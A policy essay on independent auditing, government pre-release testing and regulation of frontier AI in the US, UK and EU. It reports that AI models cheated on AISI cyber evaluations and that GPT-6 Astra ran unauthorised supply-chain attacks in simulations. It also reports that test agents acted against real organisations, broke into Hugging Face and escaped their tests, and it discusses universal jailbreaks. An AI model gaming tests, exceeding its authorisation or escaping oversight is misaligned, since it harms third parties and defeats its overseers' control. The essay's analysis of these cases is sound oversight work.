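California signed two laws on 9 September 2026. Under SB 813 (enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 813*, 2026), the state's Government Operations Agency will designate independent verification organisations with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. AB 1405 adds a lower tier, requiring anyone who sells audits of compliance with California's AI laws to register from 2029. Governor Gavin Newsom has since sped up this work with an executive order on 18 September. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that the order requires the agency to publish the criteria for designation by May 2027 and open the register that year. The order also asked for advice by 16 November 2026 on stationing the verification organisations inside AI companies.

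Developers don't have to use either tier, and SB 813 expressly lets them develop and release models in California without an audit. The legislature also removed a plan for the state to write minimum safety standards, a change welcomed by BSA, a software trade group. The law therefore provides for licensed auditors but not for the government-set outcomes that Hadfield and Clark wanted. Applicants will propose their own benchmarks and methods, and the agency will judge whether those are good enough.

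Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), by contrast, requires a yearly independent audit from 2028 but has no system for licensing auditors. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that California and New York have broadly similar rules for frontier developers, but neither requires an audit.

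The Illinois auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no notes. "Materials" clearly covers documents, but it is less clear whether it covers running a model with its safeguards off. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

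The auditor's recommendations don't bind the company, but an adverse finding could lead to a fine. A company that fails to comply with its own safety framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For any company that must be audited, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue, so the bad publicity may well matter more than the fine.

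A more serious weakness is that the company writes the framework. The auditor checks whether the company has done what the Act and its own framework require, so a company with a lax threshold could pass by following it. The Act's definition of catastrophic risk also covers expert-level help with creating or releasing a biological weapon, while for cyber it covers attacks that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight. An attack in which a criminal directs the model through each step may therefore fall outside the definition.

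Under the draft Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, auditors licensed by CAISI's director would judge whether a developer's framework and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). They would do this twice a year and whenever the director asked, and would report to the director each time. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations (Transformer, *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*).

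The draft is unlikely to pass as a single bill. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a clause in it that would restrict state laws for three years, and Transformer reports that Democratic opposition to this clause all but ended the draft's chances in the current Congress. Its sponsors have tried to pass parts of it separately.

| Scheme | Who approves auditors | Must developers hire one? | Do findings bind? | Protection from liability |
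|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | State agency | No | No | Limited: a court may take an audit into account |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Nobody | Yes, every year from 2028 | No, but breaches of the Act can bring fines | None |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | CAISI | Yes, twice a year | No | None in its sponsors' description of the auditor rules |

### Giving developers a reason to be audited

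Where audits are voluntary, developers need a reason to pay for one, and the obvious one is protection from lawsuits. An early version of SB 813, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), would have given civil immunity for harms caused by any model that an approved private body had certified. Under the enacted law, an audit done to a recognised standard is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that a model caused harm. According to Mondaq, the phrase is unclear, but courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. An audit might also help the plaintiff if it listed faults that the company then ignored.

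The legislature was probably right to drop immunity. If a certificate cancels a company's liability, the company will pay well for it and has little reason to want a demanding auditor. The people harmed would also lose their claim because of a mistake by an auditor they did not choose. Without immunity, though, California's remaining incentive is weak, and perhaps few developers will respond to it.

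SecureBio proposes a middle course, which would tie both liability protection and federal contracts to independent biological tests. Developers would also have to address the risks found, so commissioning a report would not be enough to earn protection. SecureBio wants the tests standardised so that scores can be compared across models. One candidate is BioTIER, which checks whether a model refuses dangerous biology requests even when they are disguised, while still answering harmless ones. SecureBio runs evaluations itself and would presumably gain from such a rule.

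Liability is a weaker incentive in biology than in cyber, with or without a safe harbour. A company can expect to pay for the damage if its model helps to disable a hospital system, but the damage from a pandemic could exceed everything the company owns. Beyond that point, a larger disaster would cost it nothing more. Access to government contracts does not have this limit as an incentive, but it influences only developers that want to sell to the government.

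In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compare that approach with three others. They consider only how to make developers protect their systems from theft, misuse and compromise. They studied seven American compliance regimes, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed experts. In their strictest model, Congress creates a body that sets security standards for high-risk developers, inspects them, tries to break into their systems and can suspend their operations. In the second, the government authorises developers for federal use after a third-party assessor has checked them. In the third, an industry consortium certifies developers that pass a third-party audit. The fourth relies on voluntary cooperation on matters such as intelligence and staff vetting, with no compliance regime.

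The study rates the security these models would achieve as high, medium, medium-low and low respectively, and the burden on industry falls in the same order. These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements. Private auditors appear in the two middle models, which Mitch and colleagues mark down mainly because developers can opt out, so a demanding standard would drive developers away. The federal draft would combine legal compulsion with private auditors, which none of the four models does.

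### Rating agencies and Boeing

Governments have delegated oversight to private parties before, and two of the best-known attempts ended badly. From 1975, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) recognised certain credit rating agencies, and many rules for banks and investment funds relied on their ratings. The companies issuing securities chose and paid the agency, so an issuer of mortgage-backed securities could sound out several agencies and hire the one that offered the best rating. The commission that Congress set up to investigate the 2008 financial crisis reported that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded.

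AI audits would resemble credit ratings in worrying ways. The developer would choose and pay the auditor, official recognition would guarantee auditors a market, and the event they are judging would be rare. California and Illinois both forbid fees that depend on the result, so a company can't pay extra for a good report, but it can still hire a different auditor the next year. Credit ratings were eventually tested when borrowers defaulted. If an auditor wrongly concluded that a model gives no serious help with a pathogen, the mistake might never be discovered, or might be discovered only through an epidemic.

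Boeing's case involved a different kind of delegation, in which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers appoint some of their own employees to certify parts of an aircraft on its behalf. A new flight-control system on the 737 MAX, which could push the nose down because of a single faulty sensor, contributed to two crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 that killed 346 people. A House committee found in 2020 that some of the Boeing employees with delegated authority had known of safety concerns and not told the FAA. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of such employees who responded perceived undue pressure.

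Licensed auditors would not be on the developer's staff, so the Boeing case is closer to the internal teams that the White House accord requires, but two of its lessons still apply. Boeing made the system more powerful during development without important FAA officials knowing, and a developer could similarly change a model or its safeguards after an annual audit. The FAA had also delegated so much of the work that it struggled to judge the rest. A government that delegates all its testing may eventually have no staff who can judge the quality of an audit.

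### Assigned auditors and inspectors of auditors

Supporters can answer that these were faults of design. The simplest correction is for a public body to choose the auditor and pay it from a levy on developers. A developer could then not punish a harsh report by hiring a different auditor. The levy would have a precedent in Illinois, which already charges large developers for the cost of administering its Act.

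There is good evidence for this from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants used to choose and pay their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran a two-year experiment there, published in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. For a randomly chosen group of plants, they assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under the old system had systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were usually higher. The changes led auditors to report more truthfully, and the plants reduced their pollution.

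The result only partly applies to AI. A second team can measure a chimney's emissions again and compare the results. It could also rerun a simulated network attack or a set of written virology questions, if the first auditor had recorded the token budget and the rest of the set-up. But it could not easily check a judgement that a model would not help a well-funded team to make a new pathogen. With so few developers and competent auditors, random assignment would also keep sending the same auditors to the same companies.

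Governments can also inspect the auditors. After the accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to examine firms that audit listed companies. A 2010 law also requires the SEC to have an office that examines every recognised rating agency each year. But the law forbids the SEC to regulate the substance of ratings, which limits what it can do about an agency that carefully follows a bad method. California's oversight may become similarly limited, because SB 813 requires designated organisations to report each year on their methods and funding but does not require the state agency to repeat any of their tests.

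The government would need a capable public laboratory to repeat auditors' tests, which weakens the claim that private auditors spare it from building expertise. Checking a sample of audits would still take fewer people than doing them all. Transformer reports that the federal draft would authorise $100 million for CAISI, which had about $15 million in 2026. It is unclear whether CAISI could check audits free of political pressure.

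Assigning auditors is also politically difficult. In 2010 Congress told the SEC to study a system in which a public board would assign rating agencies to issuers of complex securities. The SEC published its study in 2012 and never set up the system. The American schemes for AI auditors would all let developers choose their own auditors, although CAISI's power to order extra audits would let the government decide some of the timing.

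### Auditors and classified information

Auditors should choose their tests partly based on what intelligence agencies know about possible attackers. If an agency learns that a group already has a dangerous strain and lacks only a way to grow it in quantity, auditors should test most thoroughly whether the AI model helps with production.

The United States already clears the staff and premises of thousands of defence contractors to handle secrets, and it could do the same for a few AI auditors. But clearance takes time and would exclude many of the foreign researchers the field depends on. A cleared auditor would also be less independent of the government, which could end its business by withdrawing the clearance. A state licence doesn't help, since neither California nor Illinois can grant access to federal secrets.

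The main protection against a lazy auditor is that others can read and criticise the published report, but one that relies on classified intelligence has to leave out the reasons for its conclusion. Illinois already allows redactions for national security and public safety.

The government could instead divide the work. Auditors would check the company's controls, security and unclassified tests, while officials ran the classified tests and told the auditor only whether the model had passed. Private auditors would do most of the work in cyber, because any competent security firm can build a realistic simulated company network without secret information. Officials would do a larger share in biology, because the government would have reason to tell very few auditors what it knows about the steps attackers are missing.

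## The case for government testing without a power to block release

If officials have to run the classified tests anyway, they could run more of the ordinary ones too. Supporters of the third position want a government laboratory to test frontier models before release and tell the developer what it found, while the company still decides whether to release the model. They think the state mainly contributes knowledge, and that it can supply most of it without compelling anyone to act.

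Governments have information that no auditor can look up, such as which steps past weapons programmes failed at and which software flaws their own agencies have found and kept secret. Secret tests also stay valid for longer, because the answers to a public test can end up in the next model's training data. A government laboratory can run the same tests on every developer's models, and it can keep a result secret if publishing it would help attackers.

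The comparison can even include developers that would never sign an agreement. In July 2026 AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They did not need the company's consent, because anyone can download an open-weight model. AISI reports that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capabilities.

### How a government test works

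Neither AISI nor CAISI can demand access to closed models, so testing them requires the developer's agreement. CAISI announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, and has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that five major developers have such agreements. Meta was not among them.

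The agreements cover tests before and after release, as well as joint research. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

The developer then supplies the model, often with its safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can find out what someone could do after stealing it or getting past its safeguards. Testers also need the protected version to find out how hard the safeguards are to bypass.

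The tests range from written questions to laboratory work. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes biology tasks in which a model writes instructions for a laboratory procedure and other AI models score them out of ten. A score below five means at least one essential component is missing. Laboratory work confirmed that some of the instructions were feasible.

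AISI also ran a study in which non-experts wrote plans for recovering a virus, some with a frontier model and some with only the internet. Those with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan. As a hypothetical example, if 20% of the internet-only group had succeeded, that ratio would mean about 54% of the model group did.

The same report says that novices in AISI's internal studies can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with access to a model, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. These findings sound more worrying than the results of the randomised trial of 153 novices, but AISI gives few details, and the most motivated novices may have both used the model more and worked harder.

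Testers can easily underestimate a model. AISI staff spent two weeks improving one model's tools and instructions, which raised its score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. Their best set-up reached the same success rate as an unimproved one with about 13% of the tokens. Testers can also overestimate a model if it cheats. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, so testers have to read what the model did as well as record its score.

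Most of this work doesn't require secret information. For the part that does, CAISI can draw on other agencies through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, whose subjects include nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber security. Its founding members in November 2024 included the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the National Security Agency (NSA), ten national laboratories and the National Institutes of Health, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. By May 2026, more than 10 agencies were taking part.

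This division of work is sensible because CAISI's staff know how to get a model to perform at its best, and a weapons scientist at a national laboratory knows whether its answer is right. The agreements allow tests in classified environments, so the scientist can ask questions that are themselves secret.

Evaluators from across government regularly give feedback through the taskforce. NIST says the aim is "voluntary product improvements". A developer can fix a fault and send the testers a new version to attack. After a classified test, though, the developer may learn only that its model did too well on some type of question.

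Finally, the testers decide what to publish. AISI usually names the models in its cyber reports. In its *Trends Report*, it withholds the details of high-risk tasks and compares biological safeguards without naming the systems. The UK government (2025) said it published that report partly to build trust and improve public understanding. When NIST announced CAISI's 40 evaluations, it named none of the tested models and gave no results. Customers may therefore never see how developers compare, even though governments can compare them all on one scale.

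### What the testers found

AISI has found a universal jailbreak, which bypasses safeguards for many kinds of harmful request, in every system it has tested. The answers it obtained with these jailbreaks were almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

Some safeguards have improved a great deal. AISI tested the biological safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart. An expert defeated the first system's safeguards in 10 minutes, using a publicly known weakness that the company had apparently missed. Defeating the second system's safeguards took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak.

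Safeguards against biological misuse are among the strongest, and AISI often found those against other kinds of misuse much easier to get past. This suggests that companies can more easily block requests that have few harmless uses. Cyber would then be a difficult case, because a defender and an attacker may ask for exactly the same thing.

Protection also varied widely between companies. Some recent systems could be broken with basic jailbreaks that anyone could find, while others took specialists many hours to break. More capable models were not noticeably better protected. In data from a public attack competition, differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in how well systems resisted attacks.

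The seven-hour result may already be out of date. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so an attacker might need much less expert time.

Companies have confirmed some of the testers' findings. In September 2025 OpenAI wrote that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's engineers first thought that nobody could exploit the flaws, but CAISI showed that an attack could work about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Anthropic wrote in the same month that it had restructured its safeguards because government testers had found a universal jailbreak.

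Tests can also reveal behaviour that nobody asked for. In September 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Such attacks tamper with software that other people will install. OpenAI had already begun releasing Astra when AISI published the result.

Almost none of these findings seem to have depended on state secrets, and a well-funded private team with the same access might have made most of them. The findings are good evidence that companies benefit from skilled outsiders with enough time and full access, but weaker evidence that those outsiders must work for a government.

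Government testing also carries risks. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had acted against real people and organisations. It had given the agents internet access to mirror the tools an attacker would have. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened control of internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute resumed most evaluation work around the start of October.

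### The nuclear classifier

The best public example of secret knowledge improving a safeguard involves nuclear weapons. In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Energy Department agency responsible for the nuclear stockpile, began testing whether Anthropic's Claude models would reveal dangerous information. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top-secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

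After a year of testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. Officials wrote the list at a classification level that let them share it with the company. Anthropic used it to build a classifier that labels conversations as they happen.

The NNSA had secrets to keep and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so neither could show the other everything. Anthropic therefore wrote artificial conversations, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, and ran them through the classifier. The NNSA checked the labels, Anthropic made corrections, and they repeated the process.

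In the preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying conversations, flagged none of the harmless ones, and was right 96.2% of the time overall. Because all the errors were missed threats, these figures imply that roughly three-quarters of the test conversations were worrying. If the test used about 300 conversations, only about 80 were harmless.

Eighty harmless conversations are too few to rule out a troublesome number of false alarms. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations would flag none of the 80 about 45% of the time. In a million harmless conversations, it would raise 10,000 false alarms, while real attempts to build a nuclear weapon are presumably very rare.

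The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic used it on a share of real traffic. During events in the Middle East, it flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second system, which summarised several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also detected Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running.

The NNSA thus improved a product without revealing the secrets behind its advice, and Anthropic said it would share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum. But nuclear weapons are unusually well suited to this approach, because governments have kept the important knowledge secret since the 1940s and few people outside government need it. Much of the relevant biology, by contrast, is in published journals, and thousands of legitimate researchers ask questions close to the dangerous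 ones. A similar list for biology would probably catch fewer threats or obstruct more scientists. In cybersecurity, the purpose of a request often matters more than its content, so a list of warning signs might help even less.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

The nuclear work involved one company and one subject, whereas Executive Order 14409 was meant to make early government access routine for models with strong cyber capabilities. Section 3 of the order (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to create a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework. The order required them only to consult the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI. The White House announced on 3 August that it had finalised the framework, but did not publish it (Wang,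 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

The benchmark in Section 3(a) measures the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The NSA's director sets the threshold for a covered frontier model in consultation with the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company might learn that its model is covered without learning which results put it over the threshold.

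Under section 3(b), a developer can ask whether a model in development counts as covered, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to trusted partners. The developer can also work with officials to choose those partners. Because the partners get the model early, officials may see it well before the general public does. But the order sets no minimum period, so a developer could give officials two days and still comply.

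Thirty days is long enough to run existing cyber tests, since the median GPT-6.2 Astra run on AISI's Zero Energy test took less than a day. Creating a test takes much longer. AISI needed five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). A laboratory trial with novices could hardly fit into 30 days.

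Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models. Congress could still pass a licensing law, and section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws.

The order does not mention biology, so it would not cover a model that was poor at cyberattacks but gave excellent help with a pathogen, or provide early access to it. This gap may matter less in practice, because general-purpose models tend to improve in both fields and CAISI can test for biological risks under its own agreements. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview two months earlier may explain the order's focus on cyber. But private firms can do much of the cyber testing without secret information, so government knowledge probably adds less there than in biology.

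OpenAI submitted Astra for review although it did not have to. "But we of course did it," Altman said, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency's deputy director did not say which companies were participating.

### When a company ignores the result

Suppose CAISI concludes that a new model would give a well-funded team serious help in making a new pathogen. The developer disagrees and plans to release the model anyway. Under this position, officials can argue with the company and refuse to buy the model for government use, but they cannot delay the release.

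The government could publish its finding, which would probably embarrass the company into waiting. But if the company released the model anyway, would-be attackers would have learned from the announcement which model to use. Secrecy makes government tests more valuable, but it also weakens the main penalty for ignoring them.

Supporters can reply that a government gains from a test even if the company does nothing. Semafor's *View* argues that the real use of the American reviews is to give the government a head start in preparing for new capabilities, including in offensive and defensive cyber work. Agencies can repair their own networks before others have the model. The British response to Zero Energy shows how quickly a government can act on a test. The NCSC published advice alongside AISI's result, which included disconnecting systems that do not need the internet and making sure that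 any systems attackers reach can be isolated and recovered. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Peter Haigh acknowledged that none of the advice was new, so the test mainly added urgency.

The reply is much weaker for biology, where a month's warning might give the government time to alert DNA synthesis companies and disease surveillance teams but not to do much more. If the developer ignores a biological test result, the government has fewer ways to compensate.

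OpenAI's quick repair of ChatGPT Agent suggests that companies often act on testers' findings, especially when the fix is easy. They may be less willing to act on a finding that would delay a valuable release for months. It is difficult to know how companies have responded to any such findings, because neither they nor the American government must publish the results of a review or disclose that it took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

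A company can also avoid an unwelcome result by not submitting the model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September 2026 that AISI would not get to test new models from the two companies, and that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. The companies may not have been acting entirely on their own, since The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* cites reports that the White House had asked them to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete.

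Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in October that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". By December AISI had also tested GPT-6.2 Astra, so it had kept at least some of its access. But a government that relies on voluntary access may need another government's consent as well as the developer's.

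The American government has more leverage over its own companies than the order suggests. De Mooy (2026) argues in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that developers probably cooperate because resisting would hurt them more. She notes that the export controls on Anthropic in June shut down its frontier models for 19 days. A developer that remembers this is less likely to ignore a classified warning. But in that case, some of the influence that supporters attribute to knowledge and persuasion comes from the threat of a block.

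De Mooy would keep the tests classified and publish the thresholds that trigger a review. American export rules have worked this way for decades. The government published the encryption key length at which a product became controlled, but kept its assessment methods secret. Under De Mooy's proposal, developers would know when to submit a model, but officials would still have no answer to a company that disputed the result.

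One partial answer is for governments to publish whether a developer submitted its model, how many days testers had with it, and whether the developer released it despite an unresolved objection. In cyber, this would probably tell attackers little, since they already assume the newest models can break into networks. In biology, even an objection published without details could point attackers towards a dangerous model, so officials might reasonably decide to say nothing.

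## The case for legal duties enforced by a regulator

Supporters of the fourth position would still let a company release a model over a government's objections. But the law would require the company to assess the risks, publish and follow a safety framework, protect its models from theft, and report serious incidents. A regulator could fine companies that did not comply.

Large developers already do much of this by choice, so the duties matter most for a company that stops or never began. The California Legislature gave this reason in *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53. It found that the major developers had made published frameworks an industry practice, but that not all developers reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

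### Europe, California and New York

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can add other models. Developers must test these models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. They must also assess and reduce the risks, protect the models and their hardware, and report serious incidents. Releasing a model under an open licence does not exempt it from these duties, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains.

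The Act describes these tasks only briefly. The details are in a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed.

The Code's Safety and Security chapter requires signatories to assess four kinds of risk, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks and "cyber offence". A model poses either of these risks if it makes an attack significantly easier for malicious people or significantly more harmful, even if it only helps a human attacker. By the time a signatory releases a model, it normally has to give the Commission's AI Office a report explaining why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, but it doesn't have to wait for an answer.

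California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that exceed the same computing and revenue limits as in Illinois. They must publish a framework covering ten subjects, including capability thresholds, outside evaluators and the security of unreleased parameters. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

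California counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also play a part in the harm. California defines that part as Illinois does, which leaves the same gap for cyberattacks that a person directs.

The biological definition also has a gap, because it excludes information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model. A developer could argue that a model creates no catastrophic risk by collecting and explaining methods from journals, although a novice may need exactly that help. A court might well reject this argument, since clear instructions are not very similar to methods scattered across 40 papers.

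New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul complained that the original bill was not specific enough, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought the act closer to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the two laws now share a definition of catastrophic risk and require identical frameworks and transparency reports.

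New York adds a dedicated office within its Department of Financial Services, which can write rules and charge large developers for its costs. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), also forbids a large developer to operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The statement covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts but nothing about safety, so the requirement does not work as a safety licence. A company that fails to file pays $1,000 a day.

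| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or that the Commission designates | Developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations; most duties only if revenue exceeds $500 million | Same as California |
| Biological risk | Making attacks significantly easier or more harmful | Expert-level help with a weapon, with more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or over $1 billion of damage | Same as California |
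| Cyber risk | Making large, sophisticated attacks significantly easier or more harmful | An attack by the model without meaningful human oversight, with harm on the same scale | Same as California |
| Deadline for incident reports | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| Who enforces | The Commission, through its AI Office | Attorney general | Attorney general and the new office |
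| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

### What counts as an incident

Under the EU Code, a company has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. The shortest deadlines apply to incidents in which a warning can still protect other targets.

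California and New York share a narrower list of incidents that developers must report. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, and unauthorised access to a model's parameters that leads to death or injury. Developers must also report when a model deceives them to get around their controls, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

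OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face would probably have met none of the first three conditions, since there are no reports of injuries and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. The duty to report it would then depend on whether the agents had "deceived" their developer, which lawyers could dispute at length. If a thief copied the parameters of the world's most capable model, neither state would require a report until somebody was hurt.

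This is a worse fault in biology than in cyber. A smaller attack to learn from will usually come before a cyber disaster, but may not come before a biological one. Suppose a developer discovers that a user got past its safeguards and obtained accurate instructions for making a pathogen, and the police arrest the user before anyone falls ill. Other developers would badly need to know how the user did it, but neither state law clearly requires a report.

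California and New York both keep incident reports out of public records and will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027 and 2028 respectively. Secrecy is sensible for a report that describes a working jailbreak. But there are so few large developers that readers will probably learn very little from a summary vague enough to hide who was involved.

### The Commission's first months of enforcement

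The European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, test models itself, restrict access to them and fine their developers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The European Commission sent its first requests for information before the end of the month. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, questions about copyright and training data went to more than 30 companies, while a separate set covered safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writes that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their extra duties. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des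 informations* reported that more than 30 companies received requests, but that figure makes the safety enforcement look broader than it was.

In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told developers to get their house in order and said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is also building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself. It will then not have to rely only on what developers tell it.

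In October the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about the agents that had broken out of their tests. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) described this as the first test of enforcement. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected European companies, and how the two developers had changed their risk assessments. It had their replies by 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

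Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the replies. It had not yet penalised anyone.

The companies may have a good defence, because the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the models that broke into other companies were being tested. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission can also cite Article 55 of the Act, which requires developers to assess risks from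 a model's development as well as its use.

If the companies won, the EU's duties would not cover the unreleased models that have caused the most alarming incidents so far. The two American state laws are clearer, because both require a large developer's framework to cover the risks of internal use. The dispute also shows that formal enforcement can be slow. The Hugging Face break-in happened in July. In December, the Commission was still considering whether to open a case, and OpenAI had already begun releasing a more capable model.

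### Who writes the standard

A law can require a company to reduce a risk without specifying how much reduction is enough. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* criticizes the EU's AI Act and Code of Practice for requiring companies to reduce cyber risks without specifying by how much, by what means or how to measure the reduction. Signatories of the Code define their own levels of dangerous capability and their own criteria for acceptable risk. The AI Office can challenge these choices, but it starts from the company's draft.

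California's legislature defined how large a harm must be for the law to address it and left each company to decide which capabilities could lead to such harm. Each year a state department will review only the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers, and it can recommend changes but not make them. New York's office can demand more information, but the Act gives it no express power to set a capability threshold or reject a safeguard. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have barred the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, leaving the courts to decide what was unreasonable. The amended Act has no such rule.

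Suppose a company's framework requires stronger safeguards once a model gives novices "significant" help with a pathogen. In a trial with harmless stand-in tasks, a new model raises the novices' success rate from 10% to 20%, and the company decides that this is not significant. California's attorney general would have to prove that the company had broken its own framework, and the outcome would depend on the meaning of "significant", a word the company chose. If a regulator had instead set the threshold at a doubling of the success rate, the dispute would be about whether the trial was sound. The same threshold would apply to every developer, and no company could raise it a week before a launch.

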